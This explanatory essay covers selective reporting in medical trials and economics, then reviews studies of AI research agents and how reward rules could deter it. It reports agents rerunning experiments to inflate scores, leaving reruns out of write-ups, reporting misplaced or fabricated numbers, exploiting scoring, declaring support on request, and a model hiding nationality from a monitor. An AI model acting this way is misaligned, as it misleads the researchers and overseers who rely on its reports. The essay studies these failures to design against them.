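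Checking is also slow. COMPare spent one to seven hours on each trial, and ICMJE makes authors, not editors, responsible for explaining differences between a registry and an article. With registered reports, the journal has to make that comparison at Stage 2. Some biomedical journals publish registered reports, and *Nature* now also accepts them in medical research. But the ICMJE rule that governs most trials requires only registration, and all the medical comparisons above concern registration alone.

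### Results that never appear

Registration has been more useful for counting trials whose results are missing altogether. The US drug regulator, the FDA (2026), estimated that 29.6% of trials very likely to be legally required to report results had none on ClinicalTrials.gov. On 30 March 2026 it sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers, and its commissioner accused companies of suppressing unfavourable results.

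Penalties have been rare. In mid-2026, FDA's *Notices of Noncompliance and Civil Money Penalty Actions* listed eight formal notices sent since 2021 and no fines. *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026) reports two more letters, sent in October to Duchesnay and Addex. A company could reasonably expect no fine for withholding an embarrassing result.

The legal duty to report results still seems to help. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* covers 1,091 trials that finished between 2014 and 2017. Five years later, 19% had no results anywhere, not even in a conference abstract, and only 46% had summary results in the registry. Earlier research found summary results in the registry for 77% of trials under a US legal or funding mandate. The two groups of trials differ in other ways, but a clear obligation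 may lead many institutions to report even without fines.

### Preregistered hypotheses in economics

These figures count a trial as reported if any results appear, even if the team posts one finding and leaves out ten. In economics, Hoces de la Guardia, Miguel and colleagues (2026) counted individual hypotheses instead. For *Beyond Publication Bias*, they took 317 studies registered between 2015 and 2017 in the American Economic Association's registry for randomized trials. They split the registrations into 5,048 hypotheses, such as the effect of one training programme on one measure of income, and searched for the result of each.

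After eight to nine years, results were available for an average of 42% of the hypotheses in a study, and 64% of those results were null. For every 100 preregistered hypotheses, a reader could find roughly 27 null results and 15 positive ones, with no results for the other 58.

The high share of null results is surprising if journals dislike them. These studies had an average of 16 hypotheses each, which probably explains part of it, because an economist could build a paper around a few significant findings and report several nulls beside them. Editors at the most prestigious journals may still prefer significant findings. In the 31 studies published in the top five economics journals, 51% of the available results were null, compared with 66% in other journals. The team counted any result with a p-value above 0.05 as null, so some of these nulls may be uninformative.

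The share of missing results depends on what counts as reported. Only 20% of results appeared in the main body of a paper, matched the registered hypothesis exactly and were easy to find. Even the studies in the top five journals reported only 41% of their hypotheses.

### What persuades authors to report

Hoces de la Guardia and colleagues then ran an experiment to find out why the rest were missing. They randomly divided the studies into four groups:

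| Group | What the authors received |
|---|---|
| Control | Nothing |
| Awareness | An email encouraging them to report, with an empty results form |
| Engagement | The same email, with a form listing each hypothesis and any result the team had found |
| Resources | The pre-filled form, plus an offer of 30 hours of research assistance or $1,500 |

*Pre-registration, Reporting Guidelines and Publication Patterns in Economics* (Hoces de la Guardia, 2024), the registration for this experiment, kept the plan under embargo because participating authors could have looked it up in the same registry.

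The email with the empty form had no detectable effect on the share of results available (0.4 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.3). The pre-filled form raised it by 6.9 points, and the form with the offer of help raised it by 5.5. The difference between those two could easily be due to chance, so the team combined them into an average effect of 6.2 points. The team offered help for 88 studies. Authors expressed interest for 14 of them, used the research assistance for six and took the money for none.

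The 6.2 points overstate how much new evidence came out. More than half of the results counted as newly available were already public but hard to find, and the team had missed them. Another fifth were results the team had first judged inconsistent with the registered hypothesis. Only about 2.5 points came from results that had not been available before.

Authors were more willing to explain why a result was missing than to report it. On the forms, they gave explanations for a further 9 percentage points of hypotheses, counting only cases where the planned experiment had failed or never happened, or where nobody had collected the data. Those two reasons covered about half of all the hypotheses that authors explained. For another fifth, they had the data but had not finished the analysis, and for nearly a fifth, they thought the study had too little power.

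The newly available results were null about as often as the earlier ones (68% against 64.5%), which suggests that economists do not leave results out mainly because they are null. But the new results came from only 27 studies, whose authors chose to reply. Authors with the most to hide may not have replied, so the experiment cannot show how many of the results still missing are null.

The pre-filled form probably worked because it was specific and left the author little to do. An author who receives an empty form has to reread an old registration, find every hypothesis and match each to a result, for a paper that may have come out years ago. With the pre-filled form, she can see which six results are missing and type them in, but only because someone else has already done the search. Even so, most of the missing results stayed missing. A registry lets outsiders see what a researcher has left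 out, but it doesn't reward her for supplying it. The payment offered was for the work of reporting, and her career depends much more on her next publication.

In March 2018, the *Journal of Development Economics* began a trial of registered reports, which economists call pre-results review. Foster, Karlan and colleagues describe the trial in *Pre-Results Review at the Journal of Development Economics*. The reward is publication, so an economist whose intervention fails can still gain a paper by writing it up.

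A developer of AI research agents could build a far more complete registry than any in medicine, because software can log every experiment an agent plans and runs, and match the log to the final report in seconds. The developer would then know which results the agent had left out, but logging alone would not reward the agent for reporting them.

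## What AI research agents do with unfavourable results

Human researchers drop or reshape disappointing results because journals and employers prefer good ones. Studies from 2025 and 2026 show that AI research agents also often select what they report, even though they have no careers to protect. In some settings, however, they report null results about as readily as humans do.

An AI research agent may select favourable results because its developer built it to pick the best-looking of several experiments before writing the paper, because the user's prompt asks for a particular answer, or because it learned in training that high scores are rewarded. The cause matters because a developer can rewrite a selection step or a prompt in an afternoon, but has to retrain the agent to change what it has learned.

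### Systems that pick the best result

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tests Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that use language models to plan experiments, write and run the code, and draft a paper. The researchers invented a task that neither system could have seen in training, which was to build a program that learns a hidden rule for accepting or rejecting strings of coloured shapes.

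Machine-learning researchers normally divide their data into three parts. They train the program on the training set, compare versions of it on the validation set, and use the test set once, at the end, to estimate how well the chosen version handles new data. If they compare many versions on the test set and report the winner's score, the effect is much like p-hacking, because the winner came first partly by luck.

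Both systems run several experiments and then use a language model to choose which one to develop or report. Luo and colleagues call this component a reward function, but it does not train the agent. For each of 20 projects per system, they took five experiments that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test scores. They then reversed only the test scores, so that the experiment with the best training and validation scores had the worst test score. Each system chose ten times from the original set and ten times from the altered one. A system that ignored test scores should have made the same choices from both sets.

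| Experiment chosen | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, reversed | AI Scientist v2, original | AI Scientist v2, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst on training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Only the test scores had changed, so they must have caused the shift. The size of the shift is harder to interpret, because a program that does well in validation and badly on the test often has a bug, and a careful researcher might also avoid such a program. The experiment also measures a preference, not how much that preference inflates the scores in finished papers.

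Other tests by the same team found more restraint. In one, they corrupted enough labels that an honest method could not be expected to score above 80%, or 70% in the noisier version. A much higher score would have suggested that the system had learned from the test answers. Neither system did so in 20 runs each. In another, they set up two equally valid measures of accuracy to give conflicting results. They found no evidence that either system deliberately reported the more flattering one, and the choice depended partly on which measure the prompt listed first.

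The systems were less careful about the data. In several runs they used only part of the dataset or made up a new one, and they did not always mention this in the finished paper. The AI Scientist v2 scored between 97% and 100% in four such runs, far above the ceiling.

Luo and colleagues then tested whether another language model, acting as a reviewer, could detect such faults. For each of four faults, they gave it 200 projects, half of them faulty. It classified 51% of projects correctly from the paper alone, no better than chance, and 74% when it also had the logs and code. For selective reporting of test results, the added material raised the share of faulty projects it detected from 32% to 67%, but it also wrongly flagged 27% of the sound ones. If one paper in ten had this fault, only about a fifth of the flagged papers would actually have it (0.067 / 0.31). A developer could use the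 model to decide which papers a person should check, but it would be a poor basis for automatic penalties.

### Rerunning until the score improves

In InnovationEval, a test by the research group Epoch AI, the agents decided for themselves what to submit (Owen, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*; summarized under the same title in Owen and Bye, 2026). Each agent had to invent a new method for the later stage of training a language model that beat a strong existing baseline. Epoch AI compared the results with a method that human researchers had published too recently for the models to know. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access.

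Fable's method produced no improvement. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the gain from the human method, but this fell to 15% after Epoch AI allowed for its slower training and excluded gains from outside the rules. When they struggled to make progress, both agents repeated nearly identical training runs and let random variation raise their scores. The transcripts show that both recognized this would inflate the results. Fable described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (copies of a model saved during training). In its write-up, Fable mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some measures, while Sol left them out.

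The agents submitted the best result for each dataset separately, which inflates a score more than choosing the single run with the best average. If an agent runs a useless method ten times on each of four datasets and reports the best result for each, its average score rises by about 1.5 standard deviations of the noise in a single result. If it had to use the same run for all four datasets, it would gain about half as much, because averaging four independent errors halves the noise.

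Owen and Bye leave open whether this was intentional cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour. Newer models, which had probably seen the human method in training, also gave misleading accounts of their work. GPT-6 Astra based its entry on part of that method without mentioning it. Fable 5.1 gave up on implementing the method after several negative experiments. It then presented as its main novelty a change that had contributed little to its score.

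Agents have inflated scores on simpler tasks too. In *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, agents tried to shorten the time needed to train an image classifier to 94% accuracy. Fable's best measured improvement was 22.0%, but only 7.6% remained without the changes that exploited the scoring. In its documentation for GPT-5.6, quoted by Research & Development World, OpenAI acknowledges cases of the model "cheating on tasks and fabricating research results". METR, an outside evaluator, detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any public model it had tested before.

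### Invented numbers and misplaced ones

In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) checked how often AI research agents report numbers that no experiment produced. They used *Into the Unknown*, a benchmark in which nine agents each wrote papers on fifteen open scientific problems. A language model had audited the 135 papers for integrity and passed only 21. Most failures were mismatches between the paper and the underlying work. The audit almost never found overt cheating, such as results typed directly into the code.

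The team then traced 256 numbers from 18 of the papers by hand. About four in five of the numbers without proper support were in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. For example, an agent might report 84% accuracy for its new method when that was the baseline's accuracy. The remaining fifth were not necessarily invented, since an agent can calculate a number without saving it or take it from the literature. Earlier counts did not make this distinction. MLR-Bench, another benchmark, found fabricated or invalid results in about 80% of the cases inspected.

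A search of the agent's files for each reported value accepted 87% to 95% of misplaced numbers. A checker therefore has to establish which run each number came from.

Not all of these errors are selective reporting. A number copied from the wrong row may make a method look worse, and the switched outcomes that Goldacre and colleagues found in medical trials did not always hide a null result. Selective reporting can also use traceable numbers. If a paper reports only the best of ten runs, its result can be traced to a real run, but readers still need to know about the other nine. In the audit, Sol failed only 8% of the traceability checks on its numbers, compared with 58% for the worst agents, yet it was the agent that left its reruns out of its InnovationEval write-up.

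The failure rates also depend on which language model grades the papers. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had a different model regrade 30 of them, it passed twice as many as the first had.

### Asking for a particular answer

In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) tested whether coding agents will p-hack on request. They used the hypothesis that immigration reduces public support for social policy, which 73 human teams had already tested on the same survey data. They ran Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex 20 times each under three prompts. One was neutral. Another told the agent it was a social scientist who believed the hypothesis and favoured tougher immigration laws. The third told it to explore defensible approaches and select the results that best matched the hypothesis. The table shows how many runs concluded that the data supported the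 hypothesis.

| Prompt | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Stated belief | 5 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Request for confirmation | 18 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

Under the neutral prompt, the agents reported null results about as readily as people did. Eight of 72 human teams had found support for the hypothesis being tested, which is close to the agents' rate. The share of estimates showing no detectable effect was 77% for Claude Code, 61% for Codex and 59% for a sample of the human teams.

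The stated belief barely changed either agent's average estimate, and the small rise in supportive verdicts could easily be chance. Human teams opposed to immigration reported slightly more negative effects than neutral teams did. So on this question a prior belief swayed the agents no more than it swayed people, though a belief assigned in a prompt may be weaker than one a person really holds.

The request for confirmation changed Claude Code's verdicts far more than its estimates. The share of estimates showing a significant negative effect rose only from 19% to 26%, within the margin of error. Claude Code ran about 53 analyses per attempt, and even under the neutral prompt about ten of them showed a significant negative effect, so it could change its verdict just by giving those results more weight.

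Claude Code's plans offered limited protection. Under the neutral prompt, 11 of the 20 plans stated in advance what would count as support, and none of those 11 runs found it. When the prompt asked for confirmation, only eight plans contained such a rule, and 18 of the 20 runs declared support, including at least six of the eight with a rule. In one of those six, Claude Code replaced the test that its main analysis called for with a looser rule. Many preregistrations in sports science had similar weaknesses.

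Codex largely resisted the same request, so compliance depends on the agent. Claude Code, which complied, was following the user's instructions. The harm comes when someone reads the verdict without seeing the prompt.

A second study, *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026), tested whether agents report that they cannot produce a result. Earlier versions of the two agents received the data and code from 54 published papers. Ten of the 221 tasks lacked essential material, and the right answer was to say so. Under a neutral prompt, both agents did this every time. When they also received the published paper, Claude Code's accuracy on these tasks fell to 63% and Codex's to 90%, because they tended to copy the expected number from the paper. When the prompt also asked them to match the paper's results, Claude Code scored 70% and Codex 60%.

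The team attributes the fall in both agents' scores to the confirmatory prompt, but it measures Claude Code's fall from its score without the paper. Compared with the runs that included the paper, Claude Code did slightly better under the confirmatory prompt (63% to 70%), and only Codex did worse (90% to 60%). For Claude Code, seeing the published answer was enough to lower its score. These percentages are rough because there were only ten tasks, with three attempts at each. Still, Codex did worse under the confirmatory prompt in this study and largely resisted it in the other, so neither agent's resistance carries over reliably from one version or task to another. The team also cites earlier research in which coding agents behaved consistently under normal prompts but could change their behaviour when the prompt presented a search through different analyses as legitimate.

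### How agents handle dead ends

A researcher whose idea fails can investigate why, try another approach or write up an informative null result. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran what they call shadow evaluations to see how AI agents respond, and reported them in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished conference papers, one on precise control of a chatbot's personality and the other on detecting faults in a type of neural network. The agent had six days and $3,000 of model use for each question. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agent's papers.

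The grades were 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents started with ideas much like those of the human authors, rejected them after testing them on small datasets that were hand-picked or artificial, and presented the failures as substantial findings. They reported these null results openly, but the studies were too weak to detect much, like the drug trial with six patients. A developer who rewarded agents for every null result would be rewarding weak studies like these.

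Both agents abandoned their most ambitious goals within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course again. They finished with more than half of the model budget unspent. AI review tools pointed out many of the flaws that the human graders later found, but the agents added caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. According to Research & Development World, they also gave too much weight to the most lenient tool, which had recommended accepting early drafts, and cited it in their final reports.

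The agents did better on honesty. Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese republication of a *Nature* news story, reports that the system caught its own fabrications and did not exploit loopholes to raise its score. It also ran hundreds of experiments in a few days without getting stuck on errors. The evidence covers only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written them and already had their own solutions in mind. But Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures.

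### Learning from a literature without null results

Agents may also inherit other people's selective reporting. They learn from published papers and search them for ideas, and those papers contain too few null results. Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, argues that automated research could turn this old bias into a much faster source of error. The argument starts from a quantity that Chauhan calls the null result gap:

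gap = share of published hypotheses presented as successful − share that hold up

For psychology, Chauhan puts the first share at 92% and the second at 36%. The second figure is the proportion of findings that held up when a large project repeated 100 studies. The gap is 0.56, and rougher estimates of it are 0.60 for drug discovery and 0.35 for cancer biology.

Three stages of an automated system could then increase the bias against negative findings. A search for a hypothesis tends to retrieve papers that support it, because abstracts often leave out negative findings. A language model may turn mixed evidence into a tidy, confident summary. An automated reviewer may give higher ratings to confident, novel claims, and so determine which ideas the system pursues next. Chauhan assigns these stages multipliers of 1.4, 1.3 and 1.2, whose product is 2.18. If the resulting papers enter the literature,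 later systems will learn from them and the bias may grow.

Chauhan's example is ego depletion, the theory that self-control draws on a limited supply that runs down with use. Early studies supported it, but a large preregistered replication across many laboratories found little evidence for it. An agent that retrieved only the early papers could propose the theory again as a promising line of research.

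The first step of the argument is well supported, since comparing registered reports with standard reports shows the same excess of positive findings. The 36% figure is less certain, because a replication can fail even when the original finding is true. Chauhan also cites a study in which language models' summaries of papers made broader claims than the papers justified in 26% to 73% of cases.

Nobody has tested the amplification. Chauhan says that the multipliers are estimates that do not come from a working AI scientist, and lower values would reduce the overall amplification from 2.18 to 1.52 or 1.33. The model also requires every multiplier to be at least 1, so it cannot represent a stage that corrects the bias, such as a deliberate search for failed replications. Multiplying 2.18 by the gap in psychology gives 1.22, but a difference between two shares cannot exceed 1, and Chauhan treats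 the result only as an index. The idea that the bias grows over successive generations of papers is also conjecture.

The reproduction study provides limited, related evidence. Agents that could see a published number sometimes reported it even though they lacked the data to check it, so a published claim can lead an agent to report a result when it should say it cannot tell. A direct test would give the same agent two versions of a literature, one with the null results restored, and compare its hypotheses and conclusions.

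### Telling the causes apart

The evidence is clearest for the selection step. Luo and colleagues changed only the test scores, and the choices changed, so the fault lies at least partly in a component that a developer could remove or block from accessing those scores. Alizadeh and colleagues showed that the prompt also has an effect. With the same agent and data, changing the instruction raised Claude Code's supportive verdicts from 2 to 18. Codex's weaker response shows that a prompt's effect depends on the agent.

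The role of the reward is much less certain. InnovationEval shows agents inflating a score that evaluators had asked them to raise, but it did not compare them with agents given a different goal. The agents may have rerun their experiments because earlier training had rewarded high scores, because the instructions told them to beat a baseline, or because they had picked up the habit from human research. The shadow evaluations, which set no numerical target, reportedly produced no such exploitation, but they also used different tasks and mostly different models.

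A developer could separate these explanations by training copies of one agent on the same experiments, rewarding some copies for the result and others for the plan, and then testing them all with the same neutral prompt and no automatic selection step. None of the studies of research agents described here included this comparison, so the claim that outcome rewards teach agents to report selectively is supported only by how reinforcement learning works and by behaviour consistent with the claim.

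## Choosing what to reward and when

A developer training an AI research agent has to decide whether to reward the result, the plan, or the plan and the report in two stages, as a journal does with a registered report. This choice affects the agent's incentives to hunt for positive results, finish the study, and report it accurately.

### Three payment rules

Under an outcome reward, the agent earns 1 point if its experiment shows a significant improvement and nothing otherwise. Under a plan reward, it earns q, a score from 0 to 1 that graders give the plan before any results exist. Under the two-stage rule, it earns

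reward = a · (w₁q + w₂r)

Here r is the accuracy of the final report, also from 0 to 1, and the weights w₁ and w₂ add up to 1. The factor a is 1 if the agent followed the plan and the outcome-neutral checks passed. Otherwise it is 0, and the agent earns nothing. No term depends on whether the result is positive or null.

Suppose the method under test does nothing. An agent that runs one test at a significance threshold of 0.05 gets a false positive 5% of the time. If it runs 20 independent tests and reports the best result, its chance of a false positive rises to 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). The table gives the average reward under each rule if q and r are both 0.8 and the developer catches half of all such searches. A search she misses earns the same r as an honest report.

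| What the agent does | Outcome reward | Plan reward | Two-stage reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs one test and reports it | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Runs 20 tests and reports the best | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Files a plan and never runs the study | 0 | 0.80 | 0 |

Under the outcome reward, the searcher receives about 13 times as much as the honest agent. The plan reward removes the motive to search, but also any reason to do the study. Economists who had only registered a plan left more than half of their hypotheses without an available result, even though they could still hope to publish. An agent on a plan reward could also propose impressive experiments that it cannot carry out. Under the two-stage rule, an agent gains nothing by searching, even if the developer never notices, and receives nothing for an unfinished study.

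Because a multiplies the whole sum, an agent that ignores its plan also loses the credit for having written it. Under a small fixed penalty, it could write an excellent plan, ignore it, and keep most of the reward. But with multiplication, a careful agent earns nothing if a positive control fails because of a faulty server, which gives it a motive to fake the control or choose experiments whose checks can hardly fail. A developer could instead let the agent redesign the study and resubmit the plan, as journals usually do.

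### Mixing in an outcome reward

Most developers want methods that work, so they will be tempted to keep some outcome reward. Suppose the outcome reward gets weight λ and the two-stage reward gets 1 − λ. With a useless method, searching raises the average outcome reward by 0.59 (from 0.05 to 0.64). It lowers the average two-stage reward by 0.4, because the agent loses 0.8 half the time. Searching therefore pays when

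0.59λ > 0.4(1 − λ)

which means when λ is above about 0.40.

The threshold depends heavily on how often the developer catches searches. It falls to 0.12 if she catches a tenth of them and rises to 0.55 if she catches nine-tenths. False alarms also lower the threshold, because an agent that may lose its reward even when it is honest has less to gain from honesty. When given logs and code, the AI reviewer that Luo and colleagues tested caught selective reporting 67% of the time and raised false alarms 27% of the time. Only the 40-point difference between these rates deters searching, which puts the threshold at about 0.35.

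A developer can raise the threshold by making the outcome reward conditional on a as well, so that an agent caught searching loses both rewards. In the original example, this increases the threshold from 0.40 to about 0.60. The incentive to search is weaker when the method really works than when it doesn't. An honest test with 80% power already succeeds 80% of the time, so searching can add at most 0.2 to the outcome reward, and it is worthwhile only if λ exceeds about two-thirds.

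### Rewarding approved steps

Scoring a plan is a form of process supervision, in which graders score the steps of an agent's work as well as, or instead of, its final answer. Step scores alone do not remove the problem, because ordinary reinforcement learning adds up rewards across steps, so an agent can learn to take an early step that makes a later reward easier to get. Under the two-stage rule, it might learn to write vague plans because they are hard to violate.

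In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested a remedy called myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. The optimization is "myopic" (short-sighted) because training adjusts each step using only that step's reward. The approval is "non-myopic" because the reward includes an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be later. The overseer must judge this without seeing what happens next.

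In one experiment, a small language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then code, which the researchers graded on those tests. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but very simple tests that bad code could pass. Its reward was high, but its code did badly on tests it had not written. Under myopic training with the same step rewards, the model got less reward but wrote better code. A research agent that writes its own plan and is then graded against it is in a similar position.

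In another experiment, a model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then used the summary to decide on the loan. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model never triggered the monitor for mentions of nationality, but it encoded nationality in its tone, describing identical finances more sceptically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With myopic training, its decisions did not depend on nationality.

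The hidden signals returned when the researchers instead calculated approval for the summary by letting a fixed model finish each task and using the resulting score. This matters for the plan score because a developer might be tempted to judge a plan by running it quickly to see if the method looks promising, which would bring the outcome reward back through q.

Applying this approach to the two-stage rule would mean training the planning step on q alone. The full formula would still set the agent's reward for running and reporting the study, since q is fixed by then and only a and r can change. Vague plans would then bring no later benefit, but graders would still have to mark them down.

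The evidence comes from two-step tasks and a simple grid game, so it is weak evidence about agents that work for days. Myopic training also doesn't prevent a single step from deceiving the overseer, such as a plan that merely looks rigorous. It can also rule out good actions. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move that experts first took for a blunder and later recognized as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say their method would struggle to produce such a move because no overseer would have approved it in advance. They advised against using the method on the systems of early 2025 because they thought better monitoring would be enough for those systems.

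### Review before results and risky ideas

Journals and funders face the same difficulty with unlikely ideas. Gross and Bergstrom, in *Why ex post peer review encourages high-risk research* (2021), model it mathematically, assuming that a study is valuable to the extent that it changes scientists' beliefs. Reviewers who have the results can see how much their beliefs have changed, but those who have only a plan must guess based on what they already believe.

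Suppose reviewers think a claim has a 10% chance of being true, and an experiment would settle it. The model's numerical example measures error with the Brier score, the squared difference between a forecast and the truth. A positive result would remove an error of 0.81 (0.9²), and a negative one would remove only 0.01 (0.1²). The reviewers therefore expect the study to be worth 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09. They prefer to test a claim they consider 50% likely to be true, because that study would be worth 0.25. A researcher who has good reason to be sure the first claim is true expects her study to be worth 0.81, but she cannot be rewarded for that knowledge until the results are in.

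Gross and Bergstrom conclude that registered reports, like grant review, will favour cautious experiments, though they do not claim that the format is worse overall. Cautious experiments here are those that address questions the model's reviewers themselves find uncertain, rather than questions with obvious answers or ideas the reviewers find implausible.

One possible reply is to give extra credit for uncertain questions, but the effect depends on whose uncertainty counts. In another of the model's examples, 70% of scientists are convinced that there is no life on Mars and 30% are convinced that there is. An experiment that could settle the question is worth 1 to anyone who has to change their mind and 0 to everyone else. If reviewers consider only what they would learn, they value it at 0, because each expects to be proved right. If they consider what their colleagues would learn, the majority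 values it at 0.3 and the minority at 0.7, for a weighted average of 0.42.

A developer should give credit when graders disagree, as well as when each is unsure. Graders built on the same language model may make similar judgments and so rarely disagree, which is a reason to use several different models. Even with different models, an idea that every grader dismisses would still get no credit.

Averaging reviewers' scores can further disadvantage novel proposals. Funding agencies usually rank proposals by a simple average, and *Choose Your Moments* points out that novel ideas are less likely to get consistently high ratings. Gallo and Schmaling (2022), in *Peer review*, asked reviewers to score grant proposals from mock comments that varied in the risks and weaknesses they described. The risks predicted the scores more strongly than the strengths did. The reviewers' tolerance for risk did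 not predict their scores, so choosing more risk-tolerant reviewers might not help much.

Rewarding outcomes may not encourage boldness either. Karl, Kemeter and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that machine-learning researchers choose projects that are unlikely to fail because they usually have to beat existing methods to get published. The model doesn't account for this caution or for p-hacking. Promising a reward before the results are known protects researchers who fear a null result, but not those whose ideas the graders find absurd.

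### Exploratory research and fast iteration

Gundersen (2021), in *The Case Against Registered Reports*, checked the 20 top-ranked AI journals and found that none offered registered reports. He considered several possible reasons. The format suits only studies that test a hypothesis, and much AI research does not begin with one. The extra review also takes time in a field where being first matters, and most AI conferences have a single round of review. Despite the paper's title, he concluded that he could not build a case against the format, and he thought journals should offer it.

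Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux (2023), in *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research*, are more sceptical about preregistration in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with language. They describe a study of how a multilingual model transfers what it learns in one language to another. Transfer worked best between languages with similar structure, but the researchers could hardly have known beforehand that structure would matter more than, for example, shared ancestry. Søgaard and colleagues would require preregistration only for confirmatory studies in areas where a false positive could do serious harm, such as medicine or law.

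The objection about speed is weaker for AI agents, because a language model can score a plan in minutes, while a journal may take months to review one. But an agent that changes its code fifty times in a day cannot sensibly file a plan for every change.

A better answer is to leave exploration outside the scheme. *Preregistering NLP research* (2021) explains that exploratory research needs no preregistration, and that the patterns it reveals can become hypotheses for a later preregistered study. A developer could give the agent a fixed allowance of computing time that requires no plan and earns no reward. The agent would then benefit from exploring only if it led to better plans. If the developer rewarded the best result from exploration, the agent would again have a motive to search for good results.

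Exploration can also hide null results. In an example from Søgaard and colleagues, Hippocrates has two hypotheses about soldiers with head injuries. He examines the soldiers, finds that only one hypothesis holds up, and preregisters it. The failed hypothesis never enters the record, and the one he registers is no longer a prediction because he has already seen the data. An agent with an exploratory allowance could do the same, so the later study must use fresh data and the developer must log the exploratory runs.

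Those given an allowance may not use it boldly. From 1990 to 2006, staff at the US National Science Foundation could award small exploratory grants without outside peer review. The Good Science Project, a group that works on science funding, uses this programme to illustrate a general warning that officials may not use such powers even when policy tells them to. The agents in the shadow evaluations similarly gave up their boldest goals early, with plenty of budget left.

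Søgaard and colleagues also doubt that null results in AI research are worth as much as positive ones. A researcher can show that a technique helps by finding one setting in which it works, but to show that it doesn't help, she would have to try every model, dataset and way of implementing it. If they are right, the two-stage rule would give the same reward to claims that differ greatly in value.

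A narrower claim avoids much of this problem. The agent could propose to test whether a technique adds at least one percentage point of accuracy to a named model, on a named dataset, with a fixed amount of tuning. Any result, null or positive, would apply only to that setting. The Journal of Consumer Research similarly requires authors to say in advance what they will conclude from each possible result, and to explain how they will tell an informative null from a failed test. The journal also warns that the format does not suit speculative questions for which some possible results would teach nothing. Long shots often fit that description, which is another reason to fund them from a different budget.

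### Learning which ideas work

The two-stage rule rewards a well-tested failure as much as a well-tested success. After thousands of studies, an agent might be very good at designing clean tests of useless methods. The developer can still adopt any methods that work, but the agent has no incentive to propose more like them.

One remedy is a bonus for results that replicate, whether positive or null. Suppose a second agent repeats each test once, and the first agent earns the bonus if the two verdicts agree. If the method being tested is useless, an honest single test agrees with the repeat 90.5% of the time (0.95² + 0.05²). The best of 20 tests agrees only 37% of the time, because most of its positive findings fail to replicate. The bonus therefore discourages searching even when the developer fails to detect it.

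Rewarding agreement between a study and its repeat also favours the wrong studies. If a method works and both tests have 80% power, they agree only 68% of the time, so an agent would earn more by testing ideas that are sure to fail. Two very weak tests of a real effect, with 10% power each, agree 82% of the time because both usually miss it. Making the repeat much larger than the original would remove the advantage of weak studies, since their results would then usually disagree with the repeat. To discourage agents from testing ideas that are sure to fail, the developer could scale the bonus by how uncertain the graders were beforehand, so that confirming the obvious earns almost nothing.

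Even a well-designed replication bonus teaches the agent to get the right answer, not to find good methods. To find good methods, the agent needs information about past successes. A small outcome reward, well below the threshold for searching, is one way to provide it. A safer way is to keep every result, including null results, in a database that the agent consults when it plans. The agent could then learn from failures without losing reward for them.

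The value of such a database depends on the quality of the work in it. *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments* considers a registry linked to a journal that would guarantee publication. It warns that a failed project is almost no evidence against a technique unless somebody competent carried it out, and concludes that the drawbacks probably outweigh the benefits. One drawback, the effort of writing up null results, would be small for AI agents. Competence would still need to be checked, which the two-stage rule does through the plan score and the outcome-neutral checks.

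### Preregistration trials in machine learning

Machine-learning researchers have tried the basic idea in their own field. After a small trial in computer vision in 2019, Bertinetto, Henriques and colleagues ran a workshop at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences (*The pre-registration experiment*, 2020). Reviewers accepted papers before the authors ran the experiments, as with a registered report.

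The final papers, 23 in all, came out as PMLR's *NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning* (2021), a volume of the Proceedings of Machine Learning Research. At least four of them reported that the main idea had failed:

- Three features of the cerebellum, a part of the brain, did not make a simulated version significantly harder to fool with subtly altered inputs.
- A hybrid of a neural network and a quantum circuit achieved nothing meaningful on the Atari games Breakout and Pong.
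- A technique for correcting a network's predictions when a mechanical system changes its behaviour brought no significant improvement.
- Limiting the number of rules by which a network adjusts its own connections led to poor performance, although parallel research got a different version of the idea to work.

All four would have been hard to publish under the usual demand to beat existing methods. Other papers reported successes, including a record score for one kind of video generation. But the workshop had no comparison group of ordinary papers, and its authors had volunteered, so these results cannot show how much the format increased the share of null results.

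Accepted plans did not always lead to a paper in the volume. The 2020 programme includes a talk on antagonistic agents in a type of multi-player game, but PMLR lists no final paper under that title. The study may have appeared elsewhere or under another name. The workshop still rewarded authors with a place on the programme before they ran their experiments, much as a reward for plans would.

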